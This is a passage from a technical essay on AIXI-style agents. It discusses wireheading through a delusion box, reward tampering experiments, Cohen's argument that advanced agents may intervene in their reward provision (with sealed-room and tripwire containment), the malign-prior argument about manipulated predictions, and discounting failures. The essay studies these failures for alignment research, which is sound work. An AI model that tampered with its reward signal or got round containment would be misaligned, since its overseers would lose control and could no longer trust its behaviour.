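5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent will probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI satisfies the first two almost by definition, since it considers every computable hypothesis and explores whenever it expects exploring to increase its reward. The third depends on its prior, which would give the camera hypothesis less weight if it took longer to describe than the box hypothesis. Cohen concedes that an agent that has only ever seen chessboards might have such a bias, because a world that is just a chessboard is much simpler than an Earth with a computer simulating chess. An agent that does useful work in the physical world has to model that world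 anyway, so Cohen expects the extra description length to be small.

The fourth assumption depends on the agent's horizon. In the earlier example, an agent with 100 steps left tries the box if it thinks the attempt has more than a 1.5 per cent chance of working. With only two steps left, it would need a chance above 43 per cent, because a failed attempt would waste half of its remaining time. Cohen therefore regards short-sightedness as a straightforward way to cast doubt on this assumption, but expects many developers to want agents that plan for the long term.

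Cohen has described other designs that target other assumptions. A pessimistic agent avoids the second, and a short-sighted agent may avoid the fifth. The short-sighted agent works in a sealed room with its human operator, and tripwires end the episode if anything threatens the seal. Cohen doubts that many developers will adopt such measures unless they are trying to prevent this particular failure. The essay gives a personal, deliberately optimistic estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that every dangerously advanced agent built without such precautions will happen to violate at least one assumption.

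Some alignment researchers reject the idea that an agent would aim at reward at all. In their view, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so a robot rewarded for picking up litter may come to care about litter, and could understand its reward button without wanting to press it. They also point out that most people do not devote their lives to maximising dopamine. Cohen replies that people have innate drives they did not learn from reward. He also imagines an agent that faces one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out what produces reward and then do that.

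The video game example makes it plausible that a capable agent will track its reward closely in an unfamiliar task. It doesn't show whether the agent would win the game or change the score if it could do either. Trained agents do choose to tamper in at least some experiments. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), small agents with an action that tampered with their reward solved a simple task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without that action. AIXI's decision rule adds up rewards by definition, so the critics' dispute is not about AIXI but about whether trained systems resemble it in this respect.

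### Is the agent making a mistake?

Using the box is correct by AIXI's own decision rule, even if the agent knows that the rewards are false, because the box produces the highest possible total reward. Ring and Orseau write that, from the agent's perspective, "it is just doing its job". *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, describes wireheading as almost by definition the most rational choice for a reward-maximising agent.

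Greater intelligence therefore does not stop an agent from using the box. Ring and Orseau remark that even Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its utility, would not prevent this.

The rewards are false only relative to what the designers meant by them, so this is a failure of specification. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) likewise attributes wireheading to the incentives that reinforcement learning creates, and proposes an alternative to it. Wireheading can occur even when the designers have chosen a good measure of success, because the link between that measure and the percept can fail. The magic box reports the value of the world perfectly, and the agent still ends up covering the camera.

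Cohen argues that richer feedback would not solve this problem. People could tell the agent which of two actions is better, or what reward a different history would have earned. But the agent would still have to infer its goal from these signals, and could still conclude that the goal was to control the signals. Cohen makes an exception for agents whose designers can give them a complete model of the world. Even then, the designers would have to state the goal in terms of that model, since AIμ uses the delusion box despite knowing its environment completely.

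Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, because it has no use for false percepts. Hibbard objects that the agent's goal is very specialised and that it could still take harmful actions as a means to that goal. The agent resists the delusion box because it wants only to learn, and designers who wanted it to cure a disease or build a tower would have to give it a different goal.

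## Which failures come from an incomputable prior?

AIμ uses the delusion box although it has nothing to learn, and in the ten-step example an agent that any computer could run drops an anvil on itself. Neither failure needs AIXI's prior. Some other oddities do depend on it, but the phrase "incomputable prior" runs together three separate properties:

- No program can calculate the prior's predictions exactly.
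- Its weights depend on the reference machine, which is the universal computer that somebody chose for measuring the lengths of programs.
- It charges nothing for computation time, so a program loses no weight by running for a billion years.

A computable prior can still depend on the choice of language and ignore differences in running time. We could build a much smaller prior by running every program of up to 20 bits in some language for at most a million steps, and halving each program's weight for every bit of length. A laptop could calculate this prior, but its weights would still depend on the language, and a program that needs all million steps would count as much as one of the same length that needs ten.

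### How far out of reach is AIXI?

*On the Computability of AIXI* proves that AIXI is incomputable for every reference machine. Suppose a program could calculate AIXI's choices. Another program could then use it to create an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. This environment is computable, so it has some positive weight $w$ in AIXI's prior.

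AIXI learns to predict the rewards that its own behaviour brings, so the value it expects from following the pattern falls towards 0. Breaking the pattern is worth at least $w$, because it brings the maximum reward in this environment. Once the value of following the pattern drops below $w$, AIXI has to break it. This is a contradiction, because the pattern is AIXI's own policy. The proof works because AIXI's class contains every computable world, including worlds designed to defeat a particular program.

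The arithmetical hierarchy ranks incomputable problems by difficulty, according to how "there is" and "for every" alternate in their statements. A program stops on a given input if there is a step at which it stops, which can be confirmed by running it until it does. Stopping on every input is harder to establish because for every input there must be such a step, and no amount of running the program can confirm that. The table shows the lowest level at which Leike and Hutter's proofs place each item. "Nearly optimal" means within a chosen margin $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value.

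| Level | What a program can do | What belongs here |
|---|---|---|
| Computable ($\Delta_1$) | Give the answer and stop | A nearly optimal policy for AIμ in a computable world |
| Lower semicomputable ($\Sigma_1$) | Approach the answer from below | The probabilities in AIXI's mixture |
| Limit-computable ($\Delta_2$) | Make guesses that eventually settle, with no signal that they have | A nearly optimal policy for AIXI, if every reward received counts |
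| $\Delta_3$ | Make guesses that settle, but only with a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that knows which programs stop | The exactly optimal policy for the same agent, or a nearly optimal one if only endless histories count |
| $\Delta_4$ | The same with a more powerful oracle | The exactly optimal policy if only endless histories count |

Ties between actions are one of two obstacles that keep AIXI from being limit-computable by default. If two actions are each worth exactly 0.5, a program's estimates might be 0.48 and 0.49, then 0.497 and 0.496, and its choice could flip back and forth forever. An agent that accepts a nearly optimal policy can keep its present choice unless another looks better by a clear margin, so it stops flipping.

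The other obstacle is Hutter's older formula for an infinite horizon, which counts only the rewards in histories that never end. Applying it requires knowing which histories those are, and for some reference machines this means that even a nearly optimal policy is not limit-computable. With the formula that counts every reward received, a nearly optimal AIXI is limit-computable. The proofs leave open whether the exactly optimal policy is too.

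Leike and Hutter argue that a model of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research. A designer who can accept a loss of 0.001 in value can therefore keep AIXI as an ideal. AIμ also shows that planning is not the main difficulty, since a computer can plan nearly optimally in a computable world.

### A world with another AIXI in it

Incomputability makes AIXI impossible to run, but doesn't by itself make any of its choices strange. It does affect what AIXI can learn, because it excludes AIXI itself from AIXI's hypothesis class.

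When two AIXIs play a repeated game, each is part of the other's environment, so each faces an environment that makes incomputable choices. AIXI's class contains no such environment, because a lower semicomputable environment whose probabilities always sum to one is computable. Each player's prior therefore gives the true environment no weight, which violates the grain of truth condition.

AIXI's guarantee of accurate prediction covers only computable worlds, so it doesn't apply here. The players may still do well. If both end up cooperating at every step, a very short program can predict that. But no theorem guarantees that their behavior will become predictable. Using nearly optimal players instead doesn't restore the guarantee in general, because for some reference machines those players are incomputable too.

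Computable agents can have the same gap. AIXItl's hypotheses don't include another AIXItl, because going through all its programs takes far more time than it allows any one of them. The gap therefore doesn't require incomputability. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle itself. A larger hypothesis class built on such an oracle can include agents like the one using the class, so incomputability doesn't always produce the gap either.

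### When missing probability looks like knowledge

AIXI's mixture also loses probability whenever some of its programs stop producing percepts. This can mislead the entropy-seeking agent, which looks for percepts that are hard to predict. It values an action by the entropy of the next percept:

$$H=-\sum_{e}p(e)\log_2 p(e)$$

In their paper on knowledge-seeking agents, Leike and Hutter give this agent two equally probable worlds and two actions, α and β. No percept arrives in the cases that the table doesn't list.

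| Action | World 1 | World 2 | Mixture | Entropy | Entropy after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Percept 0, probability 0.1 | Percept 1, probability 0.1 | 0.05 for each percept | 0.432 | 1 |
| β | Percept 0, probability 0.5 | Percept 0, probability 0.5 | 0.5 for percept 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The agent can learn which world it is in only by choosing α. The entropy of α is $-2\times 0.05\log_2 0.05$, or about 0.432, while the entropy of β is $-0.5\log_2 0.5$, or 0.5. The agent therefore chooses β and learns nothing. It treats the missing half of the probability as uncertainty about the percept, although β can only produce the percept 0.

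Normalisation makes α worth one bit and β worth nothing. The mistake also requires much of α's probability to be missing. If α produced a percept with probability above 1/8, its entropy would exceed 0.5 and the agent would choose it even without normalisation.

Both worlds are computable, so the mistake doesn't require an incomputable prior. Leike and Hutter show that the normalised mixture's predictions are still limit-computable, so normalising doesn't make the prior much harder to approximate.

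A prior can be incomputable without missing any probability. In *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures* (August 2026), Wyeth constructs a mixture of all computable probability distributions over infinite sequences. Its probabilities sum to one and its predictions are limit-computable. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that no such algorithm existed.

Wyeth's method repairs candidate programs that get stuck or contradict themselves, because no program can filter them all out. It reads a program's output as a growing list of constraints, for example that the probability of a sequence starting with 01 lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and checks that some proper distribution satisfies them all. If the program gets stuck or contradicts itself, a fixed rule fills in the rest of the distribution from the constraints collected so far. A sound program keeps its distribution unchanged.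 Since a program that seems stuck may resume later, the method sometimes has to revise its answer, which is why the mixture is only limit-computable.

The new mixture predicts worse than Solomonoff's on some sequences. Wyeth's proof concerns prediction without actions, but he suggests also basing AIXI on the mixture. Such an AIXI would still have an incomputable prior, but it would have no semimeasure loss to interpret as death, and the entropy-seeker's mistake could not occur. AIXI could therefore have a universal prior without using semimeasures.

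### Can a prior make an agent obey forever?

The choice of reference machine matters little for pure prediction, since changing it changes the number of errors Solomonoff's method makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee. Unlike a predictor, which learns whether each guess was right, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

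Two computable worlds are enough to show the problem. In both, obeying a certain rule pays 0.5 per step. In the lenient world, disobeying pays 1 at every step from then on. In the strict world, it pays 0 forever. Suppose the agent gives the strict world a weight of 0.9. Disobeying is then worth

$$0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1$$

per step, so the agent obeys. As with the cliff from which AIXI never jumps, playing safe never changes the weights, so the agent goes on obeying. If it is in the lenient world, it gives up half of its possible reward forever.

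Nothing in this example is incomputable. The failure depends on the weight of 0.9 and on a punishment that never ends. If disobeying in the strict world lost the agent only one step's reward, then with 100 steps left, obeying would be worth 50 and trying disobedience once would be worth $0.1\times 100+0.9\times 99\times 0.5$, or 54.55, so the agent would try it. Leike and Hutter note that agents of this type do learn to act optimally in a class of simpler worlds where they can recover from every mistake, provided their horizon keeps growing.

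For AIXI's full class, they show how to build such a prior around any computable policy $\pi$. They start with a universal mixture $\xi$ and define an environment $\nu$ that copies $\xi$ until the agent departs from $\pi$, then pays 0 forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it counts as universal. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, the punishing environment $\nu$ and the mixture $\xi$ make identical predictions, and the weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Departing from $\pi$ has a value of at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so AIXI follows $\pi$ as long as $\xi$ gives that policy a value above $\varepsilon$. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the weight of $\nu$ stays at about 91 per cent. If $\pi$ predicts one bit in three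 correctly, AIXI sticks to it, although tossing a coin would get half of the bits right.

Leike later gave a version in which every environment has a punishing twin with much greater weight, so the result doesn't depend on AIXI's mixture being one of its own hypotheses.

Another bad machine makes AIXI indifferent between its two actions. In effect, the machine tosses a coin for each step of a fixed lifetime and, on heads, swaps the agent's action for the other one before it reaches the environment. Averaged over the tosses, both actions have the same expected reward, and the outcome of one step reveals nothing about the next toss. AIXI's behaviour then depends entirely on how it breaks ties. This machine is easier to reject as unnatural, because a lifetime of 1,000 steps would require every program to be more than 1,000 bits long.

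Requiring short translations to and from a standard machine would not exclude every dogmatic machine. A dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ needs only 4 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. Translating in the other direction mainly requires describing $\pi$ and the standard machine, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description. Someone would also have to choose the standard machine.

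The same freedom to choose a reference machine affects the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which scores an agent by its expected reward under the universal prior. An AIXI that uses one reference machine can score close to the minimum when the test uses another.

Wyeth replies that refusing a risky experiment is reasonable. An agent that sees a 90 per cent chance of permanent ruin from disobeying should not disobey just to find out what happens. He regards the reference machine as a source of initial knowledge, and points out that people can correct the agent by showing it a suitable history instead of leaving it to explore alone. In the two-world example, a single record of disobedience followed by a reward of 1 would rule out the strict world.

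This defends the agent's reasoning, but not the weight of 0.9 it starts with. In a dogmatic prior, that weight comes from the choice of machine, not from evidence. Whether AIXI's caution is sensible therefore depends on whether some machines are better justified than others, and nobody has found a natural way to choose one.

Extra exploration is the usual remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts for a while as if it were true. Here the agent would pick the lenient world one time in ten and disobey, which would correct an unjustified fear of disobeying. But an agent that keeps sampling will eventually disobey in either world, so if the weight of 0.9 was justified, its long-run expected reward falls from 0.5 per step to 0.1.

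Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores whenever it expects to learn enough. Its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero for any reference machine, and Leike and Hutter constructed a limit-computable version of it. They also warn in *Bad Universal Priors* that BayesExp has to take actions it knows will very probably be harmful or dangerous. An agent can also bring its average shortfall to zero by walking into a trap, since the best policy inside a trap may be easy to find and worth almost nothing.

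### Could simulated civilisations manipulate the prior?

A short program could simulate an entire universe for billions of years, and the universal prior would give it as much weight as any other program of the same length. In a 2016 blog post, Christiano argued that this makes the prior "malign", because the inhabitants of such a universe could influence anyone who relies on it. The argument runs as follows:

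1. A few bits are enough to specify a universe with simple laws. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule and can form very rich patterns.
2. Intelligent life evolves in some of these universes and spreads, so the program doesn't have to describe it.
3. The program needs an output rule that determines which part of the universe it reads out as its predictions, such as one cell at regular intervals.
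4. The inhabitants work out which places a simple rule would read, and take control of them.
5. There they write the percepts that an agent in another universe is receiving. The program predicts correctly and keeps its weight until the agent faces an important decision, when the inhabitants change the predictions to suit their own aims.

When Christiano retold the argument in the discussion under *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he explained why such a program might outweigh an honest one. The honest program has to locate the agent's camera, which nobody designed to be easy to find with a short output rule. The inhabitants can make their signal out of whatever is easiest to find, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. Suppose specifying either universe takes 300 bits, finding the camera takes another 200, and finding the inhabitants' signal and its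 target takes another 180. The malign program is then 20 bits shorter, so it has about a million times the weight. These numbers are invented, and whether the argument holds depends on the real ones.

The post itself objects that the inhabitants can't know the output rule. Even discovering all their laws of physics wouldn't reveal which events the program prints. With 80 output instructions and three options for each, they would face $3^{80}$ possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, and intelligence doesn't help with guessing among equally likely options. Christiano answers that they can ignore the many rules they can't influence and prepare for many of the others at once. The honest program also needs an unusual rule that happens to read a particular camera. He thinks such rules are far rarer than rules the inhabitants could exploit, but neither side calculated the proportions.

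In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that incomputability hinders the inhabitants. They live in a computable universe, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical approximation, but practical methods favour fast programs, and a program that simulates a universe is slow. If that simulation has to include the inhabitants' own universe, it also lags behind the original, so the moment they want to influence may already have passed.

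A commenter replies that influence doesn't require a complete simulation. For example, an expert on a panel can guess how a government will choose which adviser to trust without simulating the whole government. If nostalgebraist is right, however, the prior's incomputability protects against this failure instead of causing it.

Wyeth was sceptical for a different reason. He thought that if the universal prior gave a simulation serious weight, everyone else should too, and this would not count as an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) partly withdraws this objection. The prior includes no assumption that percepts reach a computer or a brain, so they could come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. An honest program therefore needs extra bits to single out a thinking observer, while simulators who want to influence decisions look for thinking observers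 anyway. People know that whatever reasons about their universe is also part of it, so they have no reason to give the simulators this advantage. The argument thus relies on the agent-world boundary as well as on unlimited computation.

Wyeth now considers the argument plausible, but says it depends on many conditions. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, because pointing to a very late time takes extra bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes, have enough computing power and perhaps coordinate with rivals. Their influence also shrinks with each important moment that passes without interference, though Wyeth expects this to happen slowly. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

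Penalizing programs for computation time might not remove the problem. Suppose a prior halves a program's weight each time its running time doubles. If the malign program runs a million times longer than the honest one, the penalty costs it about 20 more bits, which would cancel its advantage in the invented example. But the honest program also simulates a universe, so both would lose weight relative to faster programs that only approximate their results.

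In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter argues that a prior limited to short, fast programs would still predict well. Another replies that one of those programs might be a learning algorithm with its own goals, which could predict correctly until a single false prediction would advance those goals. *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* argues that Christiano's argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and can be replaced by a more general one. If that is correct, changing the prior alone would not be enough to prevent the failure.

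## What goes wrong when the agent has no time limit?

An agent that adds up undiscounted rewards forever may never collect any. Suppose it can press a button once, pressing it at step $k$ pays $1-1/k$, and there is no other reward. The button pays 0.5 at step 2 and 0.99 at step 100. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) uses this example to show that a very long life and an endless one can have completely different outcomes. An agent with a lifetime of $m$ steps waits until the last one and collects $1-1/m$, but an agent with no last step always gains by waiting one step more, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

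Hutter had described a similar world in 2000. After $s$ consecutive days of work, the agent can take up to $s^2$ days of holiday, and only holidays bring reward. With 110 days to live, it does best to work for 10 days and rest for 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of holiday. The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its first holiday, and an agent that lives forever never takes one. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* repeats the example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy", although this agent works every day.

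AIμ fails in both worlds, so endless postponement requires neither ignorance nor an incomputable prior. The agent also makes no mistake about its own hardware, and the rewards it forgoes are real. Hutter expects AIXI to discover the holiday rule after some experiments and then probably behave like AIμ.

Maximising the average reward per step doesn't help, because the rewards in any finite stretch of steps don't affect the average over an endless life. A policy that wastes the first million steps can score as well as one that wastes none.

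### What do a lifetime and a discount cost?

A fixed lifetime stops the agent from postponing forever, but makes its behaviour depend on exactly when that lifetime ends. In the button world, an agent that expects to run for 100 steps presses the button at step 100. If its operators switch it off at step 90, it gets no reward.

Discounting gives the agent a reason to act sooner. If a reward at step $k$ has weight $0.9^k$, pressing the button at that step is worth

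$$0.9^k\left(1-\frac1k\right)$$

The discounted value is about 0.486 at step 3, 0.492 at step 4 and 0.472 at step 5, so the agent presses at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.999, it waits until step 32, for a value of about 0.94. As the factor approaches 1, the best step grows without bound and the original problem returns.

The price of discounting is a limit on how far ahead the agent effectively plans. Leike defines the effective horizon at step $t$ as

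$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}$$

where $\Gamma_t$ is again the sum of all weights from step $t$ onward. Ignoring everything beyond this horizon changes a policy's value by at most $\varepsilon$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is 50 steps away is worth about 0.005, so the agent would rather have 0.01 now. Hutter points out that every effective horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

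With some discounts, the horizon grows over time. The table gives the number of steps that hold half of the remaining weight, based on formulas from Hutter's 2006 paper.

| Weight of a reward at step $k$ | Half of the weight at step 100 | Half of the weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal until step 1,000, then 0 | Next 451 steps | Last step |
| $0.95^k$ | Next 14 steps | Next 14 steps |
| $1/(k(k+1))$ | Next 100 steps | Next 1,000 steps |
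| $1/(k\ln^2 k)$ | About the next 10,000 steps | About the next million steps |

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* favours a more extreme discount, $2^{-K(k)}$, where $K(k)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $k$. The resulting horizon grows faster than any computable function. But no program can calculate these weights exactly, and the proof that a computer can plan nearly optimally for AIμ assumes a computable discount. This remedy therefore makes the agent's goal incomputable, even if its prior is computable.

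Growing horizons also make general results harder to prove. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves its theorems for constant discount factors and extends them only to weights that shrink faster than a constant factor would make them, which keeps the effective horizon bounded.

Another proposal is to leave out the discount and consider only worlds whose expected future rewards fade by themselves. This makes the total reward finite by restricting the agent's hypotheses instead of its goal, so the agent no longer considers AIXI's full class of worlds.

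### Why might an agent overturn its own plans?

Some discounts depend on how far away a reward is, not on the date it arrives. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a human example in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30 days, but after the 30 days they prefer \$100 at once to \$110 the next day.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce this reversal. Suppose a reward $n$ days away has weight $1/(1+0.2n)$. At first, the \$100 is worth 14.3 and the \$110 is worth 15.3. Thirty days later, the \$100 is worth 100 and the \$110 is worth 91.7. With a constant discount factor $\gamma$, the person would compare 100 with $110\gamma$ both times and make the same choice.

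Lattimore and Hutter proved exactly when such reversals can't occur. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that an agent at step $k$ gives to a reward at step $t$. The agent sticks to its plans in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k$$

As time passes, the remaining weights may all be rescaled, but their ratios must not change. If the weights depend only on the delay, only a constant discount factor is consistent. All the schemes in the table satisfy the condition because they attach weights to dates. Small violations, such as rounding errors, do little harm.

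Larger violations can bring back endless postponement. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always counts only the present reward and the next one. It can collect a reward only once, and that reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on. At step 1 it waits for the 2/3. At step 2 it also counts the 3/4, so it waits again, and it does this forever. Even a two-step horizon can therefore cause endless postponement if it moves forward with the agent.

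Programs that play games often search a fixed number of moves ahead, so they have this kind of horizon. Lattimore and Hutter note that it seems to cause serious problems only rarely, presumably because in most strategic games the reward doesn't keep growing the longer the agent waits. But experiments in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) produced procrastination in an agent that knew its environment and discounted future rewards hyperbolically.

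An agent that knows it will change its mind can treat its later selves as other players in a game and look for a plan that none of them would want to break. The agent with the two-step horizon has two such plans. In the first, it takes the payment at any odd step, so it takes 1/2 at step 1. Waiting would gain it nothing, because its self at step 2 would also wait and the payment at step 3 is beyond its horizon. In the second, it takes the payment at any even step, so it waits at step 1 and gets 2/3 at step 2. The agent therefore also needs a way to choose between the plans. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a further reason to use consistent discounts from the start.

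### Goals that have no best policy

Without discounting, the agent in the button world has no best choice, because whenever it could press the button, pressing one step later would be better. Example 15 in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* uses the same payoffs to show that some goals have no optimal policy.

Wyeth and Hutter exclude such goals by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so the range of possible final utilities must shrink to a single number as the history gets longer. The undiscounted button world violates this condition. After a million steps of waiting, the final utility could still be 0 if the agent never presses the button, or almost 1 if it presses later. With a discount factor of 0.9, whatever happens after step $n$ can add less than $0.9^n$, so the range shrinks to zero as $n$ grows.

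Leike shows that every environment has a best policy if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many possible actions and percepts. A designer could instead accept a policy that falls slightly short. Planning to press at step 1,000, for example, loses only 0.001. But this works only if the agent keeps to its plan. If it makes a new plan at every step and accepts any that loses at most 0.001, it can always find one that starts with waiting, so it may never press.

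### When every policy has infinite expected utility

AIXI can't rank policies by their expected total reward if it has no time limit and doesn't discount future rewards. Its prior gives positive weight to a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever the agent does. This world alone makes the expected total infinite for every policy.

One might try to avoid this by using a utility function that gives every history a finite score, but has no upper limit. Suppose the $n$th world has weight $2^{-n}$ and offers a utility of $n$. The expected utility is then

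$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}2^{-n}\,n=2$$

If the payoff in the $n$th world is $2^n$ instead, each world contributes 1 and the sum is infinite. Choosing a utility that grows slowly would seem to prevent this.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved that under a prior like AIXI's no such choice works. His theorem covers any computable utility that depends only on percepts and has no upper bound. The proof runs as follows:

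1. List all programs that might print a number, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ prints.
2. For each $n$, construct a world that runs the program responsible for $B(n)$ and then sends percepts with a utility of at least that number, whatever the agent does.
3. A computable function gives a lower bound on the weight of each of these worlds, so the weights can't shrink faster than some computable rate.
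4. $B(n)$ exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Infinitely many terms in the sum are therefore at least 1, so the sum can't settle on a finite value.

The expected utility is then infinite or undefined for every policy. If the utility also has no lower bound, the expected utility is always undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) contains an earlier form of the result, in which a computable utility has finite expectations if and only if it is bounded.

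This failure comes from combining an unbounded utility with uncertainty about the world. If the utility is bounded, the sum converges under any prior. Even an unbounded utility causes no divergence when the world is known and deterministic, because each policy then has a single finite score and there is no infinite sum to take. De Blanc also considers utilities that don't depend on percepts. His theorem doesn't apply to them, but their expectations may still diverge. AIXI's standard value function avoids the problem because its rewards are bounded and its discount weights have a finite sum.

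### Which rewards count if the world ends?

Hutter's older formula for an infinite horizon ignores every reward in a history that ends. This formula, which *On the Computability of AIXI* calls the iterative value function, first forms complete histories of length $m$ and then lets $m$ grow:

$$\lim_{m\to\infty}\sum_{e_{1:m}}\nu(e_{1:m}\mid a_{1:m})\left[\gamma_1r_1+\dots+\gamma_mr_m\right]$$

The recursive value function adds each reward as it arrives:

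$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\sum_{e_{1:t}}\nu(e_{1:t}\mid a_{1:t})\,\gamma_t r_t$$

Both formulas omit the division by $\Gamma_1$, which doesn't affect the ranking of policies. In the perilous environment, action 2 carries a risk of one half at every step. Always choosing it is worth 2/3 under the recursive formula but 0 under the iterative one, because the chance of surviving forever is zero.

Leike and Hutter explain that the iterative formula was a natural adaptation of the search methods used for games. The two formulas agree whenever an environment's probabilities sum to one, so the distinction doesn't matter for AIμ, but it does for AIXI, whose mixture always has some missing probability.

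A time limit doesn't remove the difference. AIXI's original one-line rule for a lifetime of $m$ steps includes only programs that print all $m$ percepts. In Leike and Hutter's example, the agent chooses between a reward of 1 that ends the world and a reward of 0.01 that doesn't. Even when $m$ is only 2, the rule gives the first option a value of 0, so the agent takes the second. The mistake comes from combining missing probability with the iterative formula.

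### Do the other failures depend on the horizon?

We can see what goes wrong with the anvil and the delusion box by varying the lifetime of the four agents from the ten-step example. As before, working is worth 0.8 per step, and the box shows 1 but is truly worth 0. The anvil is within reach only at the first step, where it gives 0.9 once and destroys the machine.

Agents A and B add up sensor readings, so they prefer the box whatever the time limit. Over $n$ steps the box gives $n$, compared with $0.8n$ for working. Even if Agent A were right that it could use the anvil first and the box afterwards, it would get at most $n-0.1$. A short time limit can only discourage an agent from searching for a box it doesn't yet know about.

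Agent C counts true value but expects to go on working after the anvil falls. It also behaves the same whatever the time limit, because it always expects to gain 0.1 by dropping the anvil.

Agent D, which counts true value and foresees its death, is different. With one step left, it drops the anvil, because doing so is worth 0.9 and working is worth 0.8. With two steps left, working is worth 1.6, so the agent does not drop the anvil. Agent B does the same if no box is available.

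Discounting can make an agent with an endless life act as if its life were short. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma$, working forever is worth $0.8/(1-\gamma)$. Agent D then drops the anvil if $\gamma$ is below 1/9, even though it knows that its machine could work forever.

Two other failures don't depend on the horizon. In the perilous environment, subtracting any positive amount from both rewards makes the riskier action better even for an agent with one step left. In the second, an agent that gives the strict world a weight of 0.9 expects 0.5 per step from obeying and 0.1 from disobeying, so it obeys whether it has one step left or a thousand.

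A short horizon can therefore also lead an agent to destroy itself, even without the mistaken belief that it will go on acting. If the machine could work for ten steps and Agent D counts only the first, Agent D destroys 8 units of value to gain 0.9, even though it correctly predicts what the anvil will do.

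## What still fails if the agent values the world and not its percepts?

In the ten-step example, Agents C and D avoid the delusion box only because the example gives them true value as a number. A real agent knows the world only through its percepts, so its designers need a goal about the world that the agent can still work out from its actions and observations.

### Can AIXI maximise something other than reward?

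AIXI's decision rule needs a number for each possible future, and the sum of rewards is only one way to get it. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum with a utility function $u$, which assigns a number to every history, including those that end. The value of a policy is then its expected utility:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu,u}=\mathbb{E}\left[u(\text{history})\right]$$

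This average assigns the probability missing at a given step to the history that ends there. A best policy exists whenever $u$ is continuous, which it is not in the undiscounted button world. Percepts no longer have to contain rewards, and the knowledge-seeking agents become special cases. Designers also choose the value of each history that ends, so they can set the value of death directly instead of having it default to zero reward.

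The extension allows AIXI a better goal but does not supply one, since the sum of received rewards is itself such a utility function. It does help that a history includes the agent's actions, because a utility function can then assign 0 to any history in which the agent has programmed the box, whatever its sensors show afterward.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that if some fixed policy reliably performs the task, a suitable function of the history always exists, namely one that rewards the agent only as long as it has followed that policy. In one of their grid worlds, the agent gathers diamonds by moving one step up and one step right and then stopping, so the function rewards exactly these moves. But designers who could write this function could more easily program the moves directly.

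A goal defined on histories also needs an accurate record of them. AIXI's theory assumes the agent has a perfect memory, but *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) points out that a real agent's memory is part of its environment, so the environment can change it. If a robot's utility depends on a stored record, the robot can get the same utility by erasing the entry that shows it used the box as by never using the box.

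### Why does the box lose its appeal?

*Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then scores the state of the world in that model. Hibbard took the idea from his own thinking. He couldn't see his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged their happiness by that belief. Watching a film would change what he saw and heard without changing that belief.

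In symbols, the agent looks for the program $q^*$ that best explains its history $h$. It then averages utility over the sequences of hidden states $z$ that the program may have gone through:

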